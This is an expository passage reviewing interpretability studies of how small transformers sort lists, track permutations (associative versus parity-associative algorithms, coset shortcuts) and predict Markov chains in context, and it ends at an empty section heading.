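Single-stage networks could not sort lists of consecutive integers, even short ones, while two-stage networks could. Testing on random lists would almost never reveal this difference, because only 241 of the about 10²⁵ ways to choose 16 numbers from 256 are consecutive runs. The roughly 250 million training lists almost certainly included none of these runs. Two networks can therefore both score perfectly on random lists of 16 and still differ on a kind of input that becomes typical as lists get longer.

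Training on longer lists fixed this weakness but made large gaps harder to cross. Single-stage networks trained on 32 numbers chose the correct next number 89 per cent of the time on fully consecutive lists, still too unreliable for 31 choices in a row. Those trained on 64 numbers made no mistakes. But long training lists rarely contain large gaps, and the largest gap a network could cross shrank as the training lists grew. Two-stage networks typically crossed larger gaps than single-stage networks trained on lists of the same length.

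### The two-stage solution

In two-stage networks, the role of each attention layer depends partly on the size of the gap. At small gaps, the first layer can often find the next number without the second. When the researchers removed the second layer and tested only gaps of 1, most two-stage networks still answered perfectly, although they could no longer sort ordinary lists. As the gap grows, the first layer attends less to the unsorted list and more to the separator and the numbers already written, none of which can be the answer.

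Gatmiry and colleagues confirmed this division by interfering with each layer in 23 two-stage networks. They forced the first layer to attend to a wrong number, let the change affect the output only through the route that bypasses the second attention layer, and counted how often the network then wrote that number. In a separate test, they forced the second layer to attend to a wrong number. At a gap of 1, either intervention could change the answer, but how often this happened varied widely between seeds. By a gap of 20, the first intervention had almost no effect, while the second nearly always worked.

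At medium gaps the layers seem to cooperate, with the first giving the second a hint.

1. The first attention layer attends to one or more numbers a little above the current one.
2. The first MLP turns this into an upper limit for the next number.
3. The second attention layer searches between the current number and the limit.
4. The second MLP and the output matrix produce the answer.

Suppose the network has just written 40, and the list contains 52 and 58. If the first layer attends to 58 by mistake, the correct answer, 52, is still between 40 and 58. The second layer only has to rank the values in that short range, which is easier than ranking the whole vocabulary. At average gaps, the first layer attended to the correct next number about 86 per cent of the time, and the second layer about 99.5 per cent.

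To test the hint, the researchers set the current number to 250 and forced the first layer to attend to various larger numbers. The second layer's strongest attention usually fell between 250 and the forced number. It moved up as the forced number did, but levelled off at around 300. When the first layer's attention was spread over several numbers, the second layer mostly followed the smallest.

The pattern broke down when the forced number was very close to 250, so the hint cannot explain how two-stage networks sort consecutive integers. The first layer's ability to handle small gaps is the better explanation. This ability shows in the number of candidates, meaning tokens that get more than 4 per cent of the layer's attention. At the training length, the first layer had about 1.5 candidates in two-stage networks and 3.6 in single-stage ones. At eight times that length, it had 3.1 and 8.7.

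Two-stage networks trained on lists of four numbers varied in how well they sorted long lists. Those whose first layer attended more to the unsorted list at gaps of 1 did better at length 256, with a correlation of 0.77. This is only a correlation, but it fits the proposed mechanism.

### What decides which solution a network learns

The size of the initial weights strongly affected whether a network became two-stage. Gatmiry and colleagues trained networks from 100 seeds in each condition, with a vocabulary of 128. When both layers started with random weights of standard deviation 0.01, 26 per cent of the networks became two-stage. All of them did when the second layer's standard deviation was raised to 0.013, and none did when the first layer's was raised to 0.012 instead.

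The proposed explanation is that larger initial weights produce larger gradients, so the layer that starts larger develops useful structure first. If the first layer solves the task early, little error is left to train the second. In single-stage networks, the second attention layer almost never attends to the number the network is about to write, as expected if that layer had never been useful. The researchers found no equally simple rule for changing both layers together. Very small initial weights gave each solution about half the time, very large ones nearly always gave the single-stage solution, and the results in between were erratic.

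Two-stage networks were also more common when a larger vocabulary made the task harder. Nearly all networks were single-stage with a vocabulary of 64, and most were two-stage with 512. Wider embeddings made two-stage networks less common. With a vocabulary of 256, every network with embeddings of 32 numbers was two-stage, and none with embeddings of 80 was. Networks thus tend to use the second layer when the task would be hard for one layer, even though one layer could do it.

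Even the seed and hyperparameters may not fully determine the outcome of training. Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, trained a transformer with 11,856 parameters on addition modulo 10 and counted a run as successful if it reached 70 per cent accuracy on unseen sums. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Changing the number of processor threads, which changes only this order, reversed the outcome for 49 of 300 seeds. Switching from an ordinary processor to a graphics processor reversed it for 19 of 100. The overall success rate barely changed in either case. The reversed runs switched between generalising and failing to generalise, so they do not show that rounding can switch a network from one successful algorithm to another.

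### Finding the minimum and giving change

Gatmiry and colleagues trained the same architecture on two related tasks. In the first, the network had to find the smallest of 16 numbers between 1 and 4,096, with repeats allowed. Ablation again separated single-stage from two-stage networks, but this time the single-stage ones did better on longer lists.

The two solutions had different weaknesses. Two-stage networks made more mistakes when many numbers were close to the minimum, and single-stage networks made more when numbers were repeated. Repeats may be difficult because the copies add up. If the minimum has attention score *s*₁ and each of *n* copies of the next number has score *s*₂, the minimum gets more attention than all the copies together only if

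*s*₁ − *s*₂ > ln *n*.

With ten copies, the lead has to be more than 2.3. Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that the second layer helps to make such distinctions.

Longer lists have more numbers close to the minimum, which hurts the two-stage networks, but repeats of the number that competes with the minimum remain rare. Even a list of 128 has, on average, only about 0.03 extra copies of a given number, so the two-stage networks' strength seldom matters on random lists. This account is plausible, but the researchers did not analyse these networks in as much detail as the ones that sort.

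The other task was to give change by always using the largest coin that fits. With coins of 1, 5 and 12 and a target of 30, the network should write the remainders 18, 6, 1 and 0. Without the second attention layer, the networks' accuracy here covered a continuous range rather than falling into two groups. Networks that depended more on that layer tended to do better with larger sets of coins, though the relationship was weaker than in sorting.

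### Simple solutions and generalisation

A popular explanation of why neural networks do well on new data is that they favour simple solutions. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, tested this on networks that learned yes-or-no functions of seven binary inputs. They trained the networks on 64 of the 128 possible input combinations and tested them on the rest. Networks that started from larger random weights had a weaker preference for functions with short descriptions, and did considerably worse when the correct function was simple.

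Single-stage networks, which use fewer parts, generalised better at finding the minimum but not at sorting or giving change, so the number of layers a network uses is a poor guide on its own to how well it generalises. This doesn't contradict Mingard and colleagues, who measured the simplicity of the function a network computes rather than the mechanism that computes it. A network that sorts lists of any length arguably computes a simpler function than one that sorts short lists and makes irregular mistakes on long ones.

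Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that the classical theorems of learning theory concern the simplicity of the whole class of models a learning algorithm can choose from. They know of no comparable theorem about the simplicity of an individual model. The theorems also assume that new data come from the same distribution as the training data, which is not true of lists longer than those in training.

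Urdshals and Urdshals found a case that fits this caution. They estimated each network's complexity from how sharply its error rises when its weights change slightly. The network trained on lists with smaller gaps was simpler by this measure than the standard network, but did considerably worse on the kind of list it had not trained on.

### How far the ablation test carries over

Removing one component divided the sorting networks into two groups before anyone understood either solution, whereas the measures that separated the Clock from the Pizza came from studying the two algorithms first. Removing a component works for sorting because the two solutions use different components. In the one-layer transformers trained on modular addition, attention brings the two numbers together, so removing it should break both Clocks and Pizzas.

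The test's results also mean different things in different architectures. When Gatmiry and colleagues gave each layer two heads, all the networks in one set of runs were single-stage, yet all sorted long lists. One-layer networks with two heads also sorted long lists. Using only one layer therefore does not by itself cause the failure on long lists, which is a weakness of sorting with one head.

The single-stage algorithm may not be the cause of the failures either. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, developed a method that rewrites a transformer as a program and deletes the lines that make little difference. They applied it to a sorting network that had trained on inputs shorter than 50 tokens and could handle longer ones. The resulting program has one attention step, which favours the smallest number above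 the current one, and a second step, which selects the strongest candidate. At this level of detail it is nearly the same as the single-stage solution, so the failures probably come from how a particular network implements the steps. The method might not be able to check this, because on such algorithmic tasks it failed for every network that did not generalise to longer inputs.

Removing attention layers from the end of four-layer networks revealed four types, which needed the first one, two, three or all four layers. When all layers had the same initial scale, none of the 50 networks could sort with only the first attention layer. Halving the initial scale of the later layers produced 14 that could. Every network that used at least two layers sorted long lists, but the explanation for two-layer networks did not fit them well. The researchers found no clear division by gap size, and the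 candidate sets did not keep shrinking from layer to layer.

The networks that the ablation test classes as two-stage vary, even among those with two layers. A minority fail at gaps of 1 when the second attention layer is removed. Deleting the first MLP's direct contribution to the output had little effect in 12 of 17 two-stage networks, but changed most of the answers in the other five. One network that the researchers had steered towards the two-stage solution relied unusually heavily on its second layer and generalised worse than the others.

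## Two ways language models track permutations

*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) starts from the possible algorithms, whereas Gatmiry and colleagues grouped their networks first and interpreted them afterwards. The paper lists four algorithms that a transformer could use to keep track of shuffled objects, derives a signature for each, and compares trained networks with the list. The networks matched two of the four.

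### The word problem

In the word problem, a network reads a sequence of permutations and, after each one, must name the arrangement that the permutations so far have produced. Each permutation is an action, and each arrangement is a state. With three objects (the group S₃) there are 6 possible states, and with five (S₅) there are 120. Li and colleagues chose this task partly because many other tracking problems, such as evaluating logical expressions, can be rewritten as tracking permutations of five or more objects.

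As before, BAC stands for the action that turns ABC into BAC, which swaps the first two cards. BCA moves the first card to the end, and CAB moves the last card to the front. Products in this section run from left to right, in the order of the actions, which is the reverse of the earlier convention. Take the eight actions

BAC, BCA, CBA, ACB, CAB, BAC, ACB, CAB.

Starting from ABC, they produce the states BAC, ACB, BCA, BAC, CBA, BCA, BAC and finally CBA.

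### Four candidate algorithms

The sequential algorithm works through the actions in order. Layer 1 combines the first two actions, layer 2 adds the third, and so on, so eight actions take seven layers and 100 actions take 99. Most of the experiments used Pythia-160M, which has 12 layers and so could not have tracked 100 actions this way.

The parallel algorithm finishes in a fixed number of layers, however long the sequence is. This is possible for S₃ because the problem reduces to counting. Every action is a rotation by 0, 1 or 2 places, sometimes followed by a swap of the first two cards. Each swap reverses the direction of the rotations after it. A network can count the swaps before each action, give that action's rotation a plus or minus sign, and add up the rotations modulo 3. In the example, the signed rotations add up to −2, which is 1 modulo 3, and rotating ABC by one place gives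 BCA. Four of the five swaps cancel out, and the remaining one turns BCA into CBA, the correct answer. Nobody knows of a similar shortcut for S₅, and computer scientists generally believe none exists.

The associative algorithm relies on the fact that the grouping of a product doesn't matter, so *abcd* = (*ab*)(*cd*). Each layer multiplies neighbouring blocks:

| After layer | Products on the way to the final answer |
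|---|---|
| 1 | ACB (actions 1–2), CAB (3–4), ACB (5–6), BAC (7–8) |
| 2 | BAC (1–4), CAB (5–8) |
| 3 | CBA (1–8) |

A network also needs the state at every other position, so all positions do the same thing in parallel. In layer 1, each position multiplies the action just before it by its own action. In layer 2, it multiplies the product stored two places back by its own product. Layer 3 uses the product four places back, and layer *l* uses the one 2^(*l*−1) places back. The number of recent actions each position covers doubles with each layer, from 2 to 4 to 8, until it reaches the start of the sequence. Seven layers are enough for 100 actions, since 2⁷ = 128.

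The parity-associative algorithm first computes parity, or whether each state is odd or even. A permutation is odd if it takes an odd number of swaps to make, and a product is odd if it contains an odd number of odd actions. This count doesn't depend on the order of the actions, so a network can do this for every state in a few early layers. Five of the eight actions in the example are odd, so the final state is odd and must be BAC, CBA or ACB. Parity rules out half of the possible states, leaving three in S₃ and 60 in S₅. The network then uses a tree like the one above to compute the rest of the answer, which Li and colleagues call the parity complement.

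### Deriving the signatures

The patching test uses pairs of sequences that differ only in the first action. The researchers run the network on the altered sequence, but after one chosen layer they overwrite the activations at positions 1 to *t* with those from the original sequence. They measure how far this restores the original answer with

restoration = (*D*(patched) − *D*(altered)) ÷ (*D*(original) − *D*(altered)),

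where *D* is the log probability of the original final state minus the log probability of the altered one. A value of 1 means that patching fully restores the answer, and 0 means that it has no effect.

The signature of each algorithm follows from where it stores information about the first action. In the tree for eight actions, that information starts at position 1, so patching that position is enough. After layer 1, the final answer depends on the product of actions 1 and 2, stored at position 2, and patching position 1 alone no longer helps. The relevant product is at position 4 after layer 2 and at position 8 after layer 3. The number of positions that researchers have to patch therefore doubles with each layer, while in the sequential algorithm it grows by one.

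For the parity-associative algorithm, the result depends on whether changing the first action also changes its parity. If the parity stays the same, only the complement differs, and the pattern matches that of the associative algorithm. If the parity changes, the last position already contains the wrong parity after the first few layers. Patching the earlier positions can then correct the complement but not the parity, so it only partly restores the answer. Averaged over both kinds of pair, the results should show a middle region where patching restores about half of the effect.

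The second test trains linear probes to read the state and its parity at each position from the activations after each layer. The table combines the predictions of both tests.

| Algorithm | Positions to patch after layers 0, 1, 2, 3 (eight actions) | States that a probe can read | Parity that a probe can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 1, 2, 3, 4 | One more per layer | One more per layer, or none |
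| Parallel | 1 at first, then all 8 from a fixed layer | All, from a fixed layer | All, from a fixed layer |
| Associative | 1, 2, 4, 8 | Twice as many per layer | Twice as many per layer, or none |
| Parity-associative | 1, 2, 4, 8 for the complement; parity as in the parallel algorithm | Twice as many per layer | All, from an early layer |

"None" is possible because a network can represent the six states in a way that no linear probe can divide into odd and even.

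### Two clusters of networks

For each group, Li and colleagues generated a million different sequences of 100 actions and used 90 per cent of them for training. They trained Pythia and GPT-2 models of various sizes, some pretrained on text and others starting from random weights, with the training data in up to 12 orders.

The patching results formed two clusters, one matching the associative signature and the other the parity-associative one. Both clusters appeared even among runs that differed only in the order of the data. Probing always placed each network in the same cluster as patching did. There was no sign of the sequential algorithm or of a fully parallel solution, although one exists for S₃.

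More specific tests also supported the division. When the two sequences in a pair had final states of opposite parity, patching the middle layers of the parity-associative networks made them predict states with the wrong parity, as the algorithm implies. In S₃, probes at about the second layer of these networks gave the correct state a probability of around one third, as expected from knowing only its parity.

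Only the parity-associative networks had parity heads, which are attention heads in early layers that attend mainly to odd actions. Li and colleagues scored each head by the share of sequence lengths at which it gave significantly more attention to odd actions than to even ones. The highest scores in parity-associative networks were 90 per cent for S₃ and 84 per cent for S₅, compared with 3 and 6 per cent in associative networks.

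Near the output of the parity-associative networks for S₃, the six states formed a triangular prism. One direction separated odd states from even ones, and the other two separated the states into three pairs, each with one odd and one even state. The pairings varied between runs. In one arrangement, swapping the first two cards turned each state into its partner, so the pairs were cosets of a two-element subgroup.

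Accuracy stayed high for sequences up to about the training length and then dropped steeply. In associative networks, accuracy on the state and on its parity fell below 98 per cent at the same length. In parity-associative networks, accuracy on parity stayed high at longer lengths than accuracy on the state did, which suggests that the errors came mainly from the complement. The associative networks generally did better on long sequences, and tended to learn faster and reach a lower loss.

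### What decides the outcome

Architecture and initial weights affected which algorithm a network learned much more than size did. GPT-2 networks split roughly evenly between the two algorithms, whether or not they had been pretrained. Pretrained Pythia networks tended to learn the associative algorithm, while those without pretraining tended to learn the parity-associative one. The two families differ in several ways, including how they encode positions and whether attention and the MLP run in sequence or in parallel, but the experiments did not isolate which difference matters.

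Early training shows which algorithm a network will learn. Networks that end up parity-associative first learn the parity of states along the whole sequence, and only later the states themselves. In the other networks, accuracy on parity and states improves together. To count the networks in each class, Li and colleagues therefore classified them after 10,000 training steps by their accuracy at different lengths, without waiting for the full patching and probing results. These counts are less certain than the analysis of individual networks, and some networks fitted neither class.

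Li and colleagues influenced which algorithm a network learned by training it on a different task first, whereas Gatmiry and colleagues rescaled the initial weights. Networks trained to predict parity before the S₃ task learned the parity-associative algorithm, even pretrained Pythia networks that would otherwise have tended towards the associative one. This is the easier of the two results to explain, since the network already has the parity shortcut when the main task begins.

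Predicting the next token in artificial documents made of S₃ permutations had the opposite effect. The documents came from a topic model with four topics, each favouring certain permutations, and every document mixed the topics in its own proportions. Randomly initialised networks that trained on these documents first always learned the associative algorithm afterwards, and a topic model with different preferences had the same effect. Documents of uniformly random permutations had no effect, so the statistical structure must matter. The experiments do not show how it discourages the parity shortcut.

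The researchers expected that training on short sequences first would favour the associative algorithm, because parity should be less useful on short sequences. But only two of the five GPT-2 networks learned the associative algorithm, while the other three learned the parity-associative one. All five were accurate after training on the first 25 actions, but only the associative networks could handle sequences of 50 actions without further training.

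The effect of pretraining also depends on how the task is written. When S₃ was written in plain English, with instructions such as "swap positions 2 and 3", a pretrained Pythia network had the parity-associative signature and one trained from scratch looked associative, which is the reverse of the tendency with symbols.

### What the signatures leave open

Li and colleagues describe their signatures as "necessary, but not sufficient" conditions. A network that lacks an algorithm's signature does not use that algorithm, at least in the form they describe, but a network that has the signature might still be doing something else. The agreement between patching and probing is reassuring because patching changes the network's computation, while probing only reads it. But both mainly track how far information has travelled by each layer, so any procedure that doubles its reach at each layer would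 produce much the same results.

The signatures do not show how the network multiplies two permutations. Every step in the tree is a small group multiplication, a task on which Chughtai and colleagues reached different conclusions from Stander and colleagues. Two networks could share the associative signature and still multiply in different ways. The parity-associative class is even less specific, because its description does not specify how the network combines complements. Li and colleagues found that the representations of the complement varied between runs, and they suspect that a brittle, perhaps partly memorised, mechanism computes them.

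In associative networks, the strongest attention links form a tree that reaches further back at each layer, but the tree has redundant and crossing branches. The researchers suspect that several trees overlap, and that some of them are used for predictions at other positions.

A more basic weakness is that the method can only identify algorithms on its list. Li and colleagues knew of no earlier proposal for the parity-associative algorithm, which they introduce as a way to understand real networks. They probably added it to the list because of how the networks behaved. If they had used only the three algorithms suggested by earlier work, half of the results would have looked like a faulty version of the associative algorithm.

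### Shortcuts other than parity

Later work found that parity is one of a family of shortcuts. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, trained small transformers from scratch on sequences of 100 elements from many groups. These networks tracked the exact state for only a short stretch at the start. After that, they typically identified a class of possible states and guessed almost evenly among its members, so that

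exact accuracy ≈ accuracy on the class ÷ number of states in the class.

One example is A₄, the 12 even permutations of four cards, where parity can't distinguish between states because every permutation is even. There are three ways to divide four places into two pairs, and each even permutation either leaves these three pairings in place or rotates them. The order of the rotations doesn't affect their total, so a network can add them up modulo 3. This sorts the 12 permutations into three classes of four. Between positions 17 and 100, a transformer identified the class 99.96 per cent of the time and the exact state 24.98 per cent of the time, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing within the class.

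For S₄ and S₅, parity is the only information that stays the same when the actions are reordered. Zhang and Li trained five four-layer transformers on S₅ for one comparison, and all five ended up tracking only parity. They resemble parity-associative networks that never got past the first stage of training. Depth may be part of the reason, since four layers of the associative tree can combine at most 16 actions.

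One transformer trained on S₄ used a finer shortcut that sorts the states into six classes of four and does depend on the order of the actions. It nearly always identified the correct class up to position 20, but did so only 72 per cent of the time at position 100. None of these networks solved the whole task, so they are not further examples of equally accurate solutions. They do suggest that a list of algorithms for other groups would need to include shortcuts besides parity.

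Zhang and Li also reduced the need for such a list. In a survey of nine groups, they sorted states into classes by how similar a network's outputs were, without choosing a subgroup in advance, and then checked whether these classes were cosets. The method could therefore find a shortcut that nobody had proposed. However, it identifies what a network fails to distinguish but doesn't show how the network computes the rest.

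### Why one-at-a-time networks can use other classes

Recurrent networks read one input at a time and carry a fixed-size hidden state forward, so they are well suited to the sequential algorithm. Zhang and Li trained six of them on A₅, the five-card version of A₄, and all six passed through a stage with 20 classes of three states each. The states in a class have two particular cards in the same positions and differ only in how the other three are arranged.

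This information is enough to work through the actions in order, because the next action determines where the two cards go. It is not enough for a tree, which has to combine summaries of the two halves of a sequence. Suppose the first half moves cards 1 and 2 to places 4 and 5. The network then needs the places where the second half sends the cards in 4 and 5, but the summary of the second half covers only places 1 and 2. A tree can compute parity because the parities of the two halves add up.

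A network can track the right cosets of any subgroup by updating one action at a time. To combine summaries of whole segments, it needs a normal subgroup, whose left and right cosets are the same. The survey of standard transformers found only normal subgroups, as expected of networks that combine segments. Zhang and Li caution that this observed difference does not prove that transformers cannot use other cosets. One modified transformer, which fed information from earlier positions back into the model, did go through a stage that used them.

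They also tested whether the recurrent networks used these classes by replacing a few directions of the hidden state with values from a different sequence. They replaced three directions in four of the networks and seven in the other two. Over the next 50 positions, between 90.0 and 99.9 per cent of the predictions followed the class from the other sequence. This is stronger evidence than accuracy alone, because the transferred class kept changing correctly as new actions arrived.

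### Other ways of tracking state

Transformers can work sequentially if they write down the result after each action, which removes the limit that rules out the sequential algorithm in a single pass. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on similar word problems, some with a chain of thought giving the running product after each action. Those with the chain solved problems of every length tested, from 8 to 128, but their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers erased the chain. Without a chain, the length a network could track depended on its number of layers.

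A transformer may also use different algorithms for different sequence lengths. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, studied how much training on one length helps with others, mainly in modular addition. Recurrent networks benefited from data at other lengths, while transformers gained almost nothing or did worse. This suggests that transformers learn largely separate solutions for different lengths. If that also holds for Li and colleagues' networks, a label based on sequences of one length may not apply to other lengths.

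Their networks also received the correct state after every action, which natural text rarely includes. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) reports that a small pretrained transformer, fine-tuned on code that permutes five variables, quickly lost track of the state when the code revealed it less often.

Pretrained models that read ordinary descriptions seem to use yet another method. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of objects in seven boxes, followed by instructions to put in, remove or move objects, and then asked what one box contained. At the last token before the answer, probes of CodeLlama-13B predicted whether an object was in that box with nearly 90 per cent accuracy. Probes for the locations of objects across all the boxes stayed below 30 per cent. The box's earlier contents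 were no easier to decode from earlier layers, which suggests that the model does not apply the instructions one layer at a time.

The model instead seems to collect the relevant objects in parallel once it reaches the question. To remove an object, it attaches a tag that suppresses the object everywhere, not only in the box it came from. Tang and colleagues used this to predict new kinds of mistakes, which they then observed. Cancelling the tag partly fixed these mistakes. They suspect the model differs from the permutation networks because the text names each object, so the model can look up the answer without tracking every change.

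## Four algorithms for predicting Markov chains from context

Clock and Pizza networks choose the same answers, so researchers had to examine logits and gradients to tell them apart. Prediction tasks can make this easier, because different algorithms may assign different probabilities to the same next token. Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, used such differences to draw a phase diagram mainly from outputs. They trained small transformers on random sequences and wrote four formulas for predicting the next item. They varied the training data and the length of training, and recorded which formula each network matched.

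### Learning from context

In-context learning is the ability to learn a task from the input without any change to the weights. For example, a language model given three English words with their French translations, and then a fourth English word, will usually continue with its French translation.

In 2023, Raventós and colleagues studied this ability in transformers trained on linear regression. Each task was a hidden list of numbers, β. The context contained several inputs *x* with their outputs, β·*x* plus noise, and the network had to predict the output for one more input. Networks trained on few tasks treated every context as if it came from one of the training tasks, while networks trained on many could also handle new tasks. Turnbull and Simon (2026) point out in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* that this is odd, because the predictor with the lowest possible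 training loss always assumes that the context comes from one of the training tasks. Later in 2023, Singh and colleagues reported that in-context learning can also fade as training continues.

Park and colleagues reproduced both effects with Markov chains. A Markov chain moves between states at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. The table of these probabilities is called the transition matrix. For example, a "sticky" chain with states A and B might stay in its current state 90 per cent of the time, producing sequences like AAAAABBBB. A "switching" chain with the same states might change state 90 per cent of the time, as in ABABAB. In the long run both chains spend half their time in each state, so they have the same stationary distribution.

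The chains in the study had ten states and random transition matrices. Each network was a two-layer transformer trained on a fixed set of between 4 and 2,048 chains. It learned to predict each state in a sequence from those before it. Every training sequence was new, with 512 states generated from one of the chains, so the network could memorise the chains but not the sequences.

### The formulas

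A network could use the context to identify the training chain that produced it, which Park and colleagues call retrieval. It could also estimate the next-token probabilities from the context alone, which they call inference. Either approach can count single tokens or pairs of neighbouring tokens, so there are four algorithms.

Both kinds of retrieval average over the training chains. If the current state is *i*, then

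P(next state is *j*) = Σₙ *v*ₙ*T*ₙ(*i*, *j*),

where *T*ₙ(*i*, *j*) is the probability that chain *n* moves from *i* to *j*. The weight *v*ₙ is proportional to how often chain *n* appears in training, multiplied by how well it explains the context *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ. The algorithms measure this differently:

- single-token retrieval uses πₙ(*x*₁) · πₙ(*x*₂) · … · πₙ(*x*ₜ), where πₙ is the stationary distribution
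- pair retrieval uses *T*ₙ(*x*₁, *x*₂) · *T*ₙ(*x*₂, *x*₃) · … · *T*ₙ(*x*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ).

Inference needs only counts from the context, where *k* is the number of states:

- single-token inference gives *j* the probability (number of *j*s) ÷ *t*
- pair inference gives it (1 + number of moves from *i* to *j*) ÷ (*k* + number of moves from *i*).

Suppose a network was trained equally on the sticky and switching chains and is given ABABA, which contains four switches. Pair retrieval scores the sticky chain at 0.1⁴ = 0.0001 and the switching chain at 0.9⁴ = 0.6561. Nearly all the weight goes to the switching chain, so B gets a probability of about 90 per cent. Pair inference counts two moves from A, both to B, and gives B a probability of (1 + 2) ÷ (2 + 2), or 75 per cent.

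| Algorithm | Probability that B comes next |
|---|---|
| Single-token inference | 40% |
| Single-token retrieval | 50% |
| Pair inference | 75% |
| Pair retrieval | 90% |

Single-token retrieval cannot separate the two chains, because they have the same stationary distribution, so it averages their predictions.

Pair retrieval needs less context than pair inference to predict a training chain well, but it does badly on new chains. If A and B were equally likely at every step of a new chain, pair inference would approach the correct 50 per cent as the context grew. Pair retrieval would usually end up near 10 or 90 per cent, because it bases its predictions on only the two training chains.

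### Placing a network on the map

Park and colleagues used two tests to decide which algorithm a network resembled. Both use KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when the two are the same.

The first test shuffles the context. Shuffling preserves the count of each state but destroys the information about pairs, so it should harm only the pair algorithms. The score is the increase in the network's error divided by the error of a predictor that uses only the stationary distribution.

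The other test measures closeness to the training chains. The researchers gave the network sequences from a new chain and collected its predictions into a transition matrix. They then compared this matrix with the training chains and with an equally large set of fresh random chains:

closeness = 1 − (distance to the nearest training chain) ÷ (distance to the nearest fresh chain).

The score is 1 if the predictions exactly match a training chain, and it should be near 0 for inference. The two scores divided the map into four regions, and in each region the network's predictions were close to those of the expected formula.

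To study networks near the boundaries, Park and colleagues fitted each network's predictions with a weighted mixture of the four formulas, where the weights were nonnegative and summed to one. The fit was very close, with a squared error of around 0.001 in most places and about 0.005 at the boundaries. When the researchers added four arbitrary formulas to the mixture, the added formulas got almost no weight.

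A better test of the mixture was to fit its weights only on training chains and use them to predict performance on new chains. It correctly predicted when performance would improve and when it would get worse, though the predicted error was always slightly too high. The weights are less informative where the formulas give similar predictions. For example, with enough training chains, some chain will resemble almost any new one, so pair retrieval and pair inference nearly match.

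### From inference back to retrieval

Early in training, all the networks were closest to single-token inference. Those trained on few chains then moved to single-token retrieval and later to pair retrieval. Those trained on about 64 chains or more switched abruptly to pair inference after about 600 steps. The number of chains hardly affected when they switched.

The switch did not always last. With 64 chains, pair retrieval began to replace pair inference after about 1,000 steps. Error on the training chains kept falling while error on new chains rose, so in-context learning faded in the way Singh and colleagues had reported. This happened mostly with 32 to 1,024 chains. With 2,048 chains, pair retrieval did not noticeably return within about 108,000 steps.

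Park and colleagues showed this fading by giving a network the repeating sequence 0, 1, 2, which none of the training chains was likely to produce. During the pair inference phase, the network continued the sequence with 100 per cent accuracy. After pair retrieval took over, it continued as the most similar training chain would, and its accuracy fell to a third.

More context can even make retrieval worse on new chains. With little context, retrieval spreads its weight over many training chains and predicts something like the average. As context grows, it concentrates its weight on a single training chain, but with ten states, even the nearest one is typically further from the new chain than the average of all the training chains is.

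The network and the data also affected how many chains were needed for pair inference to appear.

| Change from the standard set-up | Chains needed for pair inference |
|---|---|
| None | 64 |
| Embeddings four times as wide | 1,024 |
| Learned position embeddings | 256 |
| MLP hidden layers one sixteenth as wide | 32 |
| MLP hidden layers four times as wide | More than 64 |
| Two states instead of ten | Almost never appears, even with 2,048 |

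Most of these results make sense if retrieval is faster to learn when the network has more room to store transition matrices, or when the matrices are smaller. Larger networks seemed better at learning new chains from context when networks were compared at the same number of training steps, but smaller networks reached pair inference more easily when the amount of computation was the same.

### Different algorithms at different context lengths

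The main map is for contexts of 400 states, and the same network can be in a different phase at another context length. One network trained on 32 chains used pair retrieval on short contexts and single-token inference on longer ones. As the context grew, its error on new chains first rose, because retrieval converged on the wrong chain, and then fell as the network switched to inference.

Another network moved from single-token retrieval to pair inference as the context grew. When the researchers shuffled its input, the error fell at first, because shuffling does not affect single-token retrieval. With more context, the error levelled off and then rose slightly, because pair inference used the false transitions that shuffling had created. A phase label for a network therefore needs to specify the context length.

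### Evidence from inside the networks

A close match to a formula shows what function the network computes, but another algorithm could produce the same probabilities. In an appendix, Park and colleagues looked for signs of the four algorithms in the network's weights and attention patterns.

If a network uses retrieval, its weights must contain information about the training chains. The researchers converted the output weights of each neuron in the last MLP into next-state probabilities. They then searched for the neurons that best matched rows of a given transition matrix. The table shows the average KL divergence of the matches, so lower numbers mean a better reconstruction.

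| Number of training chains | Rows from training chains | Rows from new chains |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| 64 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 2,048 | 0.17 | 0.18 |

The network trained on four chains clearly stored them. The evidence that the network trained on 64 chains did the same is much weaker, because its neurons matched new chains almost as well as the training chains. Some good matches will also occur by chance when there are 256 neurons to choose from.

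The attention patterns were more informative. In a network with one head per layer, trained on 64 chains, both heads spread their attention widely during single-token inference. During pair inference they formed an induction circuit, in which the second head attended to the states that had followed earlier occurrences of the current state. When pair retrieval returned, the second head again spread its attention evenly. All this evidence is consistent with the four algorithms, but the researchers noted that they had not run the causal tests, such as activation patching, that could confirm that the networks use them.

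Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, did those tests on the same task. They replaced the signal along one connection at a time with its average and traced a different circuit for each phase. In pair retrieval, the first attention layer and MLP turn each pair of neighbouring states into a vector, and the second attention layer averages the vectors:

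summary = average of λ(*s*ᵢ₋₁, *s*ᵢ), and prediction = ψ(current state, summary).

Here λ encodes a pair of states, and ψ, computed by the second MLP, produces the next-state probabilities. The encoding has to be non-linear. If it just added a vector for each of the two states, the average would depend only on how often each state occurred and would lose the information about pairs.

Gibson and colleagues then took the summary from a sequence generated by one chain and patched it into the network's run on a sequence from another. The network's predictions switched to the first chain's transition matrix. Probes also suggested that the summary encodes which training chain is likely, not the transition probabilities. This is good evidence that the network performs retrieval and does not merely produce similar outputs.

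The same study also shows that two networks can have the same behavioural phase diagram but use different circuits in at least one phase. Gibson and colleagues trained a small network that could only average pair vectors and decode the result, so it could not form an induction circuit. With enough training chains and a large enough summary, it still made nearly the same predictions as pair inference. They also forced the second attention layer of a full transformer to attend evenly, which rules out an induction circuit. At a width of about 100, this transformer still produced all four phases.

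### Fit against complexity

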